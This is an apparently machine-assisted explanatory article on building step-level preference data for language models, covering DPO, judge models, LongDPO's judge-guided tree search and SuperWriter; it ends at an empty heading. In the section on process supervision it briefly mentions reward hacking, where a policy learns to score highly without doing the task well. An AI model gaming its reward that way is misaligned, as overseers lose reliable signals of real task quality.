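# Step-level preference data from tree search and model-written critiques

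## Preference training and the ranking of full responses

Preference training uses pairs of texts that answer the same request. Developers label one text in each pair as better and adjust the language model's parameters to make text like it more probable. Most chat assistants go through some form of this training after they have learned to predict text. Ordinarily both texts are complete answers, but researchers have also begun to build pairs from parts of answers. They generate a tree of alternative continuations and have a second model score each one. In some versions, the second model also writes critiques that the first model uses to rewrite its weaker attempts.

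### From tokens to the probability of an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. From the request and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one of them, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer ends. The probability of a complete answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum:

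$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before $y_t$. The policy is written $\pi$, and "policy" is the usual reinforcement learning term for a model seen as a source of samples. Because of the sum, training can change the probability of an answer only by changing the probabilities of its tokens.

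Fine-tuning on example answers updates the model token by token, making particular next tokens more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that preference training works on whole responses instead. It makes one response more likely relative to another, so the training data also includes examples of what the model should avoid.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

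A preference pair consists of two texts for the same input, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers like this format because relative judgements are often easier to obtain than calibrated scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make this point about both human and machine raters in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*. Someone can often say which of two cover letters is better without knowing whether it deserves a seven or an eight. However, a pair records only which text was preferred, not by how much.

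To get from orders back to scores, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which also underlies chess ratings. It assumes that each text has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one text beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

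Two texts with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better text a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95 percent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same prediction as 104 and 103. One can also use the model to estimate scores from a record of wins and losses, by finding the scores that make the record most likely.

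### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses Bradley-Terry in two stages. Developers first fit a separate reward model to the preference pairs, then use reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high-reward answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to pursue the same goal in a single stage.

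Their argument starts from a known fact about that goal. For any reward function $r$, the policy that best trades reward against drift is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers and very expensive even to estimate. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward through the policy:

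$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi^*(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \ln Z(x)\big]$$

Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same request, and in that difference the awkward term cancels. What remains contains nothing except probabilities that the two models compute anyway. Choosing the policy under which the observed labels are most likely then means minimising the DPO loss:

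$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x, y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

$D$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In each pair, $x$ is the request, $y_w$ is the chosen text ("win") and $y_l$ is the rejected one ("lose"). $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before preference training. The log-ratio $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. $\beta$ scales the log-ratios, $\sigma$ is the function from Bradley-Terry, and the expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin.

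If $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen text and −1 for the rejected one, then the policy gives the chosen text about 7.4 times its probability under the reference model, and the rejected text about 0.37 times. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss on this pair is −ln 0.574, or about 0.55. This is modestly lower than the 0.69 at the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical and both log-ratios are zero. If the two labels were swapped, the margin would be −0.3 and the loss about 0.85.

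An update on this pair raises the log-probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected text, with both changes scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, here about 0.043. This number is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order, so training concentrates on such pairs. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a margin of 0.3 and the same loss, although both texts have then become less probable. Lambert describes this as a core issue with DPO in practice, where the probabilities of both texts fall and that of the rejected text falls further.

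### Judge models in place of human raters

Preference training requires judgments about which text is better. In early RLHF, paid human raters made these judgments, but reading is slow. At 250 words a minute, one person needs 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word answer, so reading four such answers to each of 2,500 instructions just once would take more than 3,300 hours.

A judge model, a language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human, does this work in a small fraction of the time. Two results from 2023 led researchers to accept this substitution. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained models on machine-made preference labels for summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, and got performance comparable to training on human labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared strong judge models with 58 experts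 and thousands of ordinary users, and found agreement above 80 percent, about the same as agreement among the experts. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and related methods now contain machine judgements, with a leading model rating other models' outputs to determine which are preferred and which are rejected.

In statistical terms, the developer has replaced the probability that a human prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that a machine does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, leaves open how closely the second probability tracks the first and how its bias affects later training. Recent measurements are less encouraging about machine judges than those of 2023. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) took panels of human annotators, replaced one human label per item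 with a model's label, and checked whether the labels still agreed about as well as before. The default setting allows at most a 10 percent increase in disagreement. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used the prompting technique that suited it best. This need not contradict the older figure, which concerned only chatbot answers, because Omar and colleagues found that the outcome depends mainly on the task.

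Judge models may also prefer formatted text more strongly than people do. In an experiment from *Judging the Judges* (2026), people and models compared the same 30 pairs of answers, in which one answer had headers, bullets and bold type and the other was plain prose. The human readers favoured the formatted answer in 57 percent of their verdicts, while four of the five judge models did so nearly every time. Only two people took part, so the human figure is rough, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that alone. "Chosen" in a machine-labelled dataset means that the judge scored the text higher, so the training signal includes whatever the judge overvalues.

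### Outcome and process supervision

Feedback can also differ in how much text it covers. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the finished answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) made this comparison well known in mathematics with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Lightman and colleagues point out that both forms of feedback carry the same information about a correct solution, because every step is right. When a solution is wrong, outcome supervision shows only that it contains a mistake, while process supervision also shows where the mistake is.

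Lightman and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of feedback and used them to pick the best of many solutions to a problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process-supervised model picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-supervised model. The experiment tested only selection among finished solutions, and the researchers deliberately did not train the model that wrote them. A later survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), finds that process rewards are often better for selection and search but have a less clear advantage in online reinforcement learning, where noisy step scores can lead to reward hacking (the policy learns to get a high score without doing the task well).

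Unlike a math problem, an essay has no answer key, so supervision of long-form writing relies on a judge's opinion. The judge evaluates the whole text in outcome supervision and one passage at a time in process supervision.

### Ranking four complete answers

Full-response ranking is the standard way to turn a judge's opinions into preference pairs. Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LongDPO*, ran it as the baseline for their own method, as follows:

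1. Take an instruction from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot.
2. Have the policy write four complete responses to it.
3. Score each response, and label the one with the highest score "chosen".
4. Draw one of the other three at random, and label it "rejected".
5. Combine the resulting pairs with UltraFeedback, an existing dataset of machine-judged preferences, and train with the DPO loss.

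Pukdee and colleagues call this construction Best-vs-Random, as distinct from Best-vs-Worst, which always rejects the lowest-scored response. Because the rejected response is drawn at random, it is the second best of the four in a third of the pairs on average, so many comparisons are close. No pair compares the second-best response with the third or fourth.

The best of sixteen responses tends to beat the best of four, but Pukdee and colleagues show that sampling more candidates involves a trade-off. A larger set typically widens the gap between chosen and rejected text, which makes each comparison more informative, but it also concentrates the chosen texts at the top of the range and leaves the middle thinly covered. They recommend sampling many candidates when labels are scarce and few when generation is the bottleneck. Long answers take a lot of compute to generate, so by that rule a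 small number such as four is reasonable. Their theory concerns reward models, but DPO fits an implicit reward with the same Bradley-Terry objective, so the same trade-off should apply at least roughly.

### One label for five thousand words

Suppose the policy is instructed to write the history of a family firm and produces 5,000 words. The answer is well organised and lively, except for one 150-word passage in which the founder signs a contract in 1940, despite having died in 1931 according to the second chapter. The judge reads the whole text and gives it one score.

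If that score is the highest of the four, the answer becomes the chosen text. DPO then raises the log-probability of the whole sequence, and since this is a sum over tokens, the update pushes up the tokens of the impossible contract along with everything else. If another answer wins and this one is randomly drawn as the rejected text, the update pushes down all 5,000 words, including the 97 percent with nothing wrong in them. The label doesn't indicate where the fault lies in either case. SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages the log-probabilities instead of summing them, adjusts for length but still applies a single weight to the entire answer.

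Some of this should average out over many pairs. If the judge notices contradictions, they will appear more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones, and training will slowly pick up the difference. It will take longer when such faults are rare and when the answers vary in many unrelated ways, as long answers do. Faults are also more likely in long answers. Ping and colleagues list logical inconsistencies, fabricated content and unmet requirements as typical weaknesses of models that handle long contexts. In the preprint of their paper, they say that feedback on the final result alone doesn't adequately guide the intermediate steps.

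LongDPO is the most complete example so far of step-level preference data for long-form writing. During a tree search, a policy model with 7 or 8 billion parameters generates four possible next steps for a partial response, each up to 2,048 tokens long, and a 70-billion-parameter judge model scores them. If even the best step scores poorly, the judge writes critiques that the policy uses to produce a better one. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of next steps instead of pairs of complete answers.

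## Growing a search tree over partial responses

A search tree holds many unfinished versions of one answer. Its root is the request alone, and every other node is a partial response, the beginning of an answer. A branch leads from a node to one of its children, which adds one more step to the end. Children of the same node are siblings, and a node without children is a leaf. A node's depth is the number of steps from the root.

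For the history of the family firm, the policy might write four different openings, which become four nodes at depth 1. If it then writes four continuations of the best opening, these are siblings at depth 2. Because they share the same opening, any difference in quality between them comes from the last step, so two siblings can form a step-level pair.

### Where one step ends

In mathematics, a step is usually a line or a sentence of reasoning. Software can simply split the text at line breaks or full stops, and each step tends to make one claim that a reader can check. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, used steps of this size to search over arithmetic and commonsense problems. They limited each step to 64 tokens and each whole sequence to 512.

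Developers can also have the model mark the boundaries by starting each block with a section heading or a label such as "Step 3:". Each block can then be as long as its content requires. This works only if the model uses the labels consistently, because a missing label merges two steps into one.

LongDPO uses passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, as its steps. Sentence-sized steps would suit an essay badly because a single sentence of a family history is seldom good or bad on its own, and a 5,000-word answer would need a tree hundreds of layers deep. With 1,500-word passages, four layers are enough, but the longer steps make the signal coarser. The 150 words about the founder's impossible contract would make up a tenth of their step, compared with 3 percent of the whole answer. A label on the step would therefore be more precise than a label on the whole answer, but it still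 wouldn't identify the faulty sentence.

A step can be at most 2,048 tokens long, and Ping and colleagues don't specify any other point at which it should end. If there is none, the policy stops at the limit, possibly in the middle of a sentence. An answer of fewer than about 1,500 words would also fit into a single step. Its tree would have one layer, and the "step-level" pair would be an ordinary pair of complete responses.

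### The four phases

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) comes from programs that play board games such as Go. In its classic form, the program estimates how good a position is by playing the game to the end many times, partly at random, and counting the wins. Each simulated continuation is called a rollout, and "Monte Carlo" refers to the use of chance. There are too many positions to explore equally, so the program spends most of its effort on moves that have done well so far and some on moves it has hardly tried.

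The classic algorithm repeats four phases: selection, expansion, simulation and back-propagation. LongDPO keeps three of these and replaces simulation with evaluation by a judge model:

1. **Selection.** The search picks the node to extend next, using a formula that combines the node's value with the number of earlier visits to it. It skips nodes that contradict the earlier text.
2. **Expansion.** The policy writes four alternative next steps for that node.
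3. **Evaluation.** The judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reads the request, the partial response and the new step. It rates the text from 1 to 5 on seven principles, and the average becomes the node's value.
4. **Back-propagation.** When the search reaches a leaf, it uses the leaf's value to update the parent's value and adds to the parent's visit count.

The tree has a maximum depth of 4. If the search expands one node per layer, the policy writes 16 steps for each request, compared with 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 steps if the search expanded every node.

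Expansion is useful only if the four children differ, so the policy samples them at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of 1, tokens are drawn with exactly the probabilities the model computes, and lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. At 0.7, two tokens with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent would be drawn about 64 and 36 percent of the time. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so all four children would be the same text.

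The policy's earlier training affects variety too. Xie and colleagues compared search trees for one arithmetic problem from a policy fine-tuned for one epoch (one pass through the examples) and for three. The one-epoch policy produced more varied text, and its search found more routes to the correct answer.

### Choosing the node to expand

A search that always extended the highest-scoring node would never return to a promising alternative that it had passed over. MCTS programs therefore add a bonus for nodes with few visits. The rule in the ACL version of the LongDPO paper is

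$$\text{UCB}_i = v_i + \alpha\sqrt{2\ln\frac{N_i}{1+n_i}}$$

where $v_i$ is the value of node $i$, $n_i$ is its visit count and $N_i$ is the visit count of its parent. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", the name of a family of rules for dividing trials between options of uncertain worth. The standard member of the family is UCB1:

$$\text{UCB1}_i = v_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_i}{n_i}}$$

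Suppose a parent has five visits, one from its own expansion and four that went on to its children, and set $\alpha$ to 1:

| Child | Value | Visits | LongDPO bonus | LongDPO total | UCB1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.4 | 2 | 1.01 | 4.41 | 4.67 |
| Second | 3.1 | 1 | 1.35 | **4.45** | 4.89 |
| Third | 2.9 | 1 | 1.35 | 4.25 | 4.69 |
| Fourth | 2.6 | 0 | 1.79 | 4.39 | **unlimited** |

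LongDPO's rule picks the second child, although the first has the higher value. UCB1 picks the fourth, which has no visits, because dividing by zero makes that child's bonus infinite. UCB1 therefore tries every child once before trying any child twice. LongDPO's rule adds 1 to the visit count, so the search can put off a step that looks poor. It can't put the step off forever, because an unvisited child's bonus keeps growing with its parent's visits. If the values in the example stay the same, the search picks the second child, then the first, then the fourth. The delay is sensible when a single visit can require writing four passages of 1,500 words.

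In the example, the search selects the first child if $\alpha$ is below about 0.87 and the fourth if it is above about 1.14. Ping and colleagues don't give the value they used, so a reader can't tell how much their search favored exploration. UCB1's usual derivation also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, while LongDPO's scores run from 1 to 5, so the same bonus is smaller relative to a typical difference in value.

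The two rules also behave differently over a long search. If a child always receives half of its parent's visits, its bonus when the parent has 10 visits is 1.01 under LongDPO and 0.96 under UCB1. By 1,000 visits, UCB1's bonus has shrunk to 0.17, because 500 trials leave little doubt about the child's value. LongDPO's has risen slightly, to 1.18, because it depends almost entirely on the child's share of the visits and not on how much evidence has accumulated. The difference would hardly show in a tree only four layers deep with few visits.

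The formula changed between versions of the paper. In the first arXiv version, from February 2025, Ping and colleagues divided $N_i$ by $n_i$ alone, which gives a new child an unlimited bonus, as in UCB1. The "1 +" appears in the ACL version, published in July 2025. The order for trying new nodes after an expansion also changed, from average reward in the first version to UCB score in the ACL version. These orders are the same for four new siblings, which all have the same bonus because they share a parent and have zero visits.

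### A memory pool of facts

LongDPO also keeps a memory pool, a list of facts from the steps it has selected, and checks new candidates against it. The judge model does most of the listing and checking. For example, if the search selects a second step in which the founder of the family firm dies in 1931, LongDPO adds that fact to the pool and checks candidates for the third step against it.

1. The judge extracts factual statements from the step. Its prompt excludes introductions, transitions, summaries and inferences. It also requires a clear subject in place of a pronoun, so "He died in 1931" becomes a sentence with the founder's name in it.
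2. The judge compares each statement with its own knowledge. The search discards statements that conflict with that knowledge and adds the rest to the pool.
3. The policy writes four candidates for the third step. The software cuts the highest-ranked one into chunks of 128 words, about a dozen for a full-length step.
4. A small embedding model converts the facts and the chunks into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. For each fact, the software keeps only the chunks with a similarity of at least 0.8.
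5. The judge reads the fact alongside those chunks and decides whether they contradict it. If they do, the search skips the candidate and checks the next one in the ranking.

The first layer needs no check, because the pool is still empty.

The similarity threshold saves judge time, since thirty stored facts and twelve chunks make 360 pairs, most of them irrelevant. But it can also exclude a contradiction. A passage about the signing of a contract in 1940 may score below 0.8 against a sentence about a death in 1931, in which case the judge won't compare them. The filter works best when the later passage returns to the same subject, for example by giving a different year for the founder's death.

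Checking facts against the judge's own knowledge is awkward for fiction. In a novel where Napoleon won at Waterloo, the judge would probably mark his victory as conflicting with its knowledge. The search would then leave the victory out of the pool, and a later chapter could contradict it without penalty. Invented people cause less trouble because the judge can mark statements about them "Unsure", and the published rule removes only statements that conflict. The prompt also has the judge record the result in a field named "Validity", where "True" means that the statement contradicts its knowledge, so a model could easily fill it in the wrong way round.

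Ping and colleagues tested the pool by training the Qwen-based policy on data from searches with the pool and from searches without it. They evaluated the results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven fact-checking datasets in which a model decides whether a source text supports a claim. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50 percent.

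| Model | Average balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 72.92 |
| Trained on data collected without the memory pool | 72.30 |
| Trained on data collected with the memory pool | 73.67 |

The model trained with the pool did better than the one trained without it on nine of the eleven datasets. The largest gain was 3.9 points, on one set of news summaries, but the average gain was only 1.4 points, and the comparison covers just one of the two policies. The test also doesn't show whether the model writes long texts with fewer contradictions, which is the pool's purpose, because it measures only how well the model checks claims against a document.

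### An earlier search with rollouts

Xie and colleagues published their search the year before LongDPO, and it is much closer to the version of MCTS used in games. Their policy was the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B, and its tasks were problems with known answers, such as school mathematics and science exams. To choose the next step, they used a rule named PUCT, which adds the policy's own opinion to the formula:

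$$Q(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s')}$$

Here $s$ is a partial response, $a$ is a possible next step, and $s'$ is the partial response with that step added. $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the step, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ is a constant. $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to the step, reduced for long steps to discourage rambling. If two steps have equal values and visit counts, the one with the larger $p(a \mid s)$ scores higher under PUCT. LongDPO's formula has no such term, so the policy's probabilities affect LongDPO's tree only through sampling, which makes likely continuations appear more often among the four children.

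After choosing a step, the search continues to select and expand until it has a complete answer or reaches the length limit. This is the rollout. A correct final answer counts as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an unfinished one as 0, and the search adds the policy's own estimate that the reasoning is right. The reward $r(s,a)$ of a step is the change in this total from before the step to after it. The search then works back from the end of the answer to the root and updates each value on the way:

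$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma V(s'), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow \frac{\sum_a N(s')\,Q(s,a)}{\sum_a N(s')}$$

$V$ is the average value of the possible continuations, weighted by visits, and $\gamma$ is a discount on future rewards. Suppose a step has a reward of 0.1 and two continuations, one visited three times with a value of 0.9 and the other visited once with a value of −0.7. Their weighted average is (3 × 0.9 − 0.7) / 4 = 0.5. With $\gamma$ at 1, the step's value becomes 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. Most of that value comes from later parts of the answer, which aren't visible in the step's own text.

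One published tree shows how far this can move the search from the policy's own probabilities. The question was how many oxygen molecules are needed to balance the equation for burning methane. At the last step, the policy gave two competing continuations nearly equal probabilities, 0.38 and 0.39. After the search, one had a value of 0.71 and the other −0.45.

The gain was also large across whole test sets. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the untrained policy answered 60.6 percent correctly when it always took the most likely next token. With the search, it reached a correct answer on 83.0 percent. The search uses the answer key, so the second figure is not a fair measure of the policy's ability, but it does show that the policy could often produce the correct lines of reasoning that a developer would want as training data.

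Xie and colleagues ran five passes of the search for each step of an answer and made the tree wider at the start than further down. For commonsense questions, using four candidates at the first step and two at later ones produced models that did better on five of seven test sets than using three throughout, although most of the differences were small. Even with these short steps, the search took about two minutes per arithmetic problem, and covering all 24,000 problems once would have taken a single A100 graphics processor about 30 days.

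| | LongDPO | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Long-form writing | Arithmetic and commonsense reasoning |
| Longest step | 2,048 tokens | 64 tokens |
| Candidates per expansion | 4 | 5, then 3 (arithmetic); 4, then 2 (commonsense) |
| Maximum depth | 4 | 4 (arithmetic); 3 (commonsense) |
| Selection rule | Value plus a bonus for few visits | PUCT, which also uses the policy's probabilities |
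| Basis of a new step's value | Judge's score of the text so far | Finished answers and the policy's self-evaluation |
| Passes | Not published | 5 per step |

### How much of LongDPO is Monte Carlo tree search

LongDPO's lack of rollouts doesn't settle whether its search is MCTS. AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, also evaluates new positions with a neural network instead of playing the games out, and researchers still describe its search as MCTS. However, AlphaZero goes through its tree many times before each move. Results from deep in the tree change the values near the root, which affects the moves it examines next.

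The number of passes therefore matters for LongDPO. Suppose the search goes down the tree only once. It writes four openings, keeps the best consistent one, writes four continuations of that, and so on to the fourth layer. At every selection the candidates are new siblings with equal bonuses, so the visit counts and $\alpha$ have no effect. Back-propagation happens only after the search has made all its choices. With a single pass, the procedure can be fully described as a greedy search guided by a judge, with a filter for contradictions, without reference to MCTS.

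If the search made several passes, the bonus could send it back to an opening it had skipped, and values from deeper nodes could influence that decision. LongDPO would then be a real tree search, though a small one, with a judge in place of rollouts.

The published description fits a single pass down the tree better. The search collects one preference pair per layer, and in the method's first version the two steps in a pair share the same prefix, as they would on one path down the tree. But a selection rule with visit counts makes little sense unless the search returns to nodes it has already seen. In the ACL paper, Ping and colleagues promise public code on GitHub, which could settle the question. Their page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, listed the trained Qwen model in April 2025 but no search code. Based on the paper, "judge-guided tree search" is the safer description.

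The difference matters for faults that show up late. Suppose one version of the second step kills the founder in a dramatic fire, and another keeps him alive through a duller chapter. A judge that reads only as far as the second step may well prefer the fire. But if the request also asks for the founder's quarrel with his grandchildren in the 1950s, killing him makes the rest of the answer much harder to write. A rollout might expose the problem, because failures in the later chapters would lower the value of the version with the fire.

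Rollouts would take a lot of compute here, though. Finishing an answer from the first layer can take another 6,144 tokens, and a single rollout per candidate would give only a rough estimate. A family history also has no answer key, so a judge model would have to score the finished text anyway. Ping and colleagues avoid rollouts by having the judge evaluate the incomplete answer.

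## What a judge's score of unfinished text means

A score for an unfinished answer can measure how good the text is so far, or predict how good the finished answer will be if the policy continues from there. Researchers use the term "node value" for both, but the two kinds of score can rank the same pair of passages in opposite orders.

### Two openings for one history

Suppose the request asks for a 5,000-word history of the family firm that explains why it collapsed, and the policy has written two openings. The dull one sets out who held the shares, the terms of a loan from 1928, and a will that divided the firm between two sons. Later chapters can build on all of this: the loan falls due, the brothers block each other's votes, and the collapse makes sense when it comes. The brilliant one begins at the auction of the factory in 1987 and reveals, in 1,500 gripping words, who ruined the firm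 and how. It leaves nothing to explain, so the policy fills the remaining 3,500 words with repetition. The scores might look like this:

| Opening | Score as it stands | Average score of finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, loan and will | 3.1 | **4.2** |
| Auction | **4.5** | 3.3 |

A developer will mark the auction as chosen if they label by immediate quality, but as rejected if they label by expected outcome.

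The expected outcome has a simple definition. If $s$ is the partial response and $R$ is the score of a finished answer, then

$$V^{\pi}(x,s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\, s)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

where $y$ is a finished answer that begins with $s$. The policy $\pi$ is part of the definition. A skilled novelist could tell the story backwards from the auction, and for that writer the brilliant opening might have the higher value. Immediate quality doesn't depend on who writes the rest.

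The average score over several rollouts is a Monte Carlo estimate of $V$. If the scores of finished answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error is 0.3 with four rollouts and 0.15 with sixteen.

Research on mathematical reasoning makes the same distinction. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves "process reward model" for a model that evaluates whether the current step is correct, and uses "value model" for one that predicts success from that point on. Liu and colleagues note that a correct step does not always improve the chance of a correct answer. For example, a student can expand a bracket correctly and be no closer to the solution. The survey by Liu and colleagues also describes two hybrids, BiRM and DuaShepherd, each a single model with separate outputs for correctness and for the chance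 of success.

### Seven principles, rated from 1 to 5

In LongDPO, the judge rates a text on seven principles:

1. It is accurate and free of factual errors.
2. It meets the user's purpose and needs.
3. It is non-toxic and safe.
4. It follows the formatting requirements and is logically consistent.
5. Its information is diverse and comprehensive, with little repetition.
6. It is a pleasure to read.
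7. It is insightful and gives the user further avenues for thought.

The judge writes a brief analysis and then, for each of seven principles, spreads weights over the ratings 1 to 5. If the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, the rating is 0 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.7. The score of the text is the average of the seven ratings.

Fractional ratings help separate four siblings that might otherwise all get a 4. However, the judge writes the weights as text, so they aren't the probabilities the model computes for each rating and may not reflect its real uncertainty. The prompt is also inconsistent, because it calls for five weights per principle and then, at the end, for a single number.

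When a judge's scores are averaged, a strength can cancel a fault. The passage in which the founder signs a contract nine years after his death might score two points lower than a consistent but dull sibling on logical consistency, and one point higher on both reading experience and insight, which would give the two passages the same average. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule for complete answers in *Less Data, Better Alignment*. They keep an answer as a good example only if it scores at least 7 out of 10 on each of helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, so a high score on one can't make up for a failing score on another.

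The rating guidelines also assume a finished answer. A 5 requires a response that covers every aspect of the request, and the description of a 2 includes incomplete content. The prompt doesn't mention that the text may be only the first quarter of a longer response. Read literally, the prompt requires a low rating on the second principle for every opening. This wouldn't affect the ranking if all four siblings lost the same number of points, but they may not. A passage that rushes to a conclusion looks more complete than one that leaves questions unresolved, so the wording may favour the auction over the shares and the loan.

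The paper also doesn't make clear how much of the text each score covers. Its formula scores the new passage and treats the earlier passages as context, but the published prompt has only two slots, one for the request and one for the response. If the software puts the whole text into the response slot, siblings at the fourth layer share three quarters of that text, which would make them harder for the judge to tell apart.

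An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that skill at scoring complete texts doesn't carry over well to partial ones. They took a 72-billion-parameter reward model that gives one score to a complete mathematical solution and applied it to each step separately. They tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Results are reported as F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. The reward model's average F1 was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for a model of the same size that they had trained on step labels. Yet the two were almost equal at picking the best of eight complete solutions, with accuracies of 68.9 and 69.3 percent. Unlike a fixed reward model, a general model such as LongDPO's judge can adapt to a prompt, so its performance may drop less on partial text, but LongDPO's prompt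 gives it little help.

### Which score decides the label

LongDPO labels steps by their immediate score. Ping and colleagues choose the sibling with the highest average rating among those without consistency errors. The values that the search passes back from the leaves influence which node it extends next, but LongDPO doesn't use them to label steps. In the example, LongDPO would choose the auction.

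Xie and colleagues label steps by the value $Q$, which reflects the results of finished answers. Among sibling steps, they mark the one with the highest $Q$ as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. With enough rollouts, their method would select the shares and the loan.

Using the backed-up values in LongDPO would only partly fix this, because a parent's value mixes the judge's scores of shorter and longer texts. That value's meaning depends on how often the search has passed through the parent node.

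The problem is worst at the first layer, where most of the answer is still unwritten, and mostly disappears by the last, where little or nothing is left to write. A capable judge may also look ahead, though none of the seven principles requires it, and mark down an opening that reveals everything.

### Passing final quality back through a tree

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SuperWriter*, built a method for long-form writing that uses the quality of finished texts. Their 7-billion-parameter model works in three stages. It plans a text, writes a draft and then refines the draft. For each request, they grow a tree with 5 plans, 4 drafts per plan and 3 refinements per draft, which makes 60 finished texts. The scoring then runs from the leaves to the root:

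1. A judge model, QwQ-32B, scores each finished text three times on six criteria, which depend on the type of request. The average is the text's score.
2. The software ranks the 60 texts. The top ten get +2, the next ten +1, the middle twenty 0, the next ten −1 and the bottom ten −2.
3. A draft's value is the average over its three refinements.
4. A plan's value is the average over its four drafts.

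If a draft's refinements rank 4th, 15th and 33rd, they get rewards of +2, +1 and 0, and the draft's value is 1. If the other three drafts from the same plan have values of 0.33, 0 and −0.33, the plan's value is 0.25. The rewards depend only on rank, so they aren't affected by how generous or harsh the judge is about a particular request.

This approach suits plans especially well, because a plan has little quality of its own as writing and a developer mostly wants to know what texts it leads to. The dull opening about shares and loans is similar, since its value comes from the chapters that follow.

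The drawback is the amount of text to generate and judge. For a 5,000-word answer, 20 drafts and 60 refinements come to about 400,000 words, and the judge reads each refinement three times. One pass down LongDPO's tree produces at most about 24,000 words. Wu and colleagues also call their procedure Monte Carlo tree search, but it has no selection phase because the tree has a fixed shape and the model fills in every branch.

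The measured benefit was small. On WritingBench, a set of 1,200 writing tasks that a trained critic model scores from 1 to 10, the model averaged 8.47 after fine-tuning on the three stages. DPO on pairs from the tree raised this to 8.51. Most of the improvement over the original model's 7.43 had therefore come before any preference training. The 0.04 gain is weak support for the claim, in the abstract of Wu and colleagues' paper (ACL, July 2026), that the DPO step is effective. The experiment also didn't test labeling plans and drafts by their immediate scores, so it can't show whether final quality makes a better label.

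### Monte Carlo estimates against judge labels

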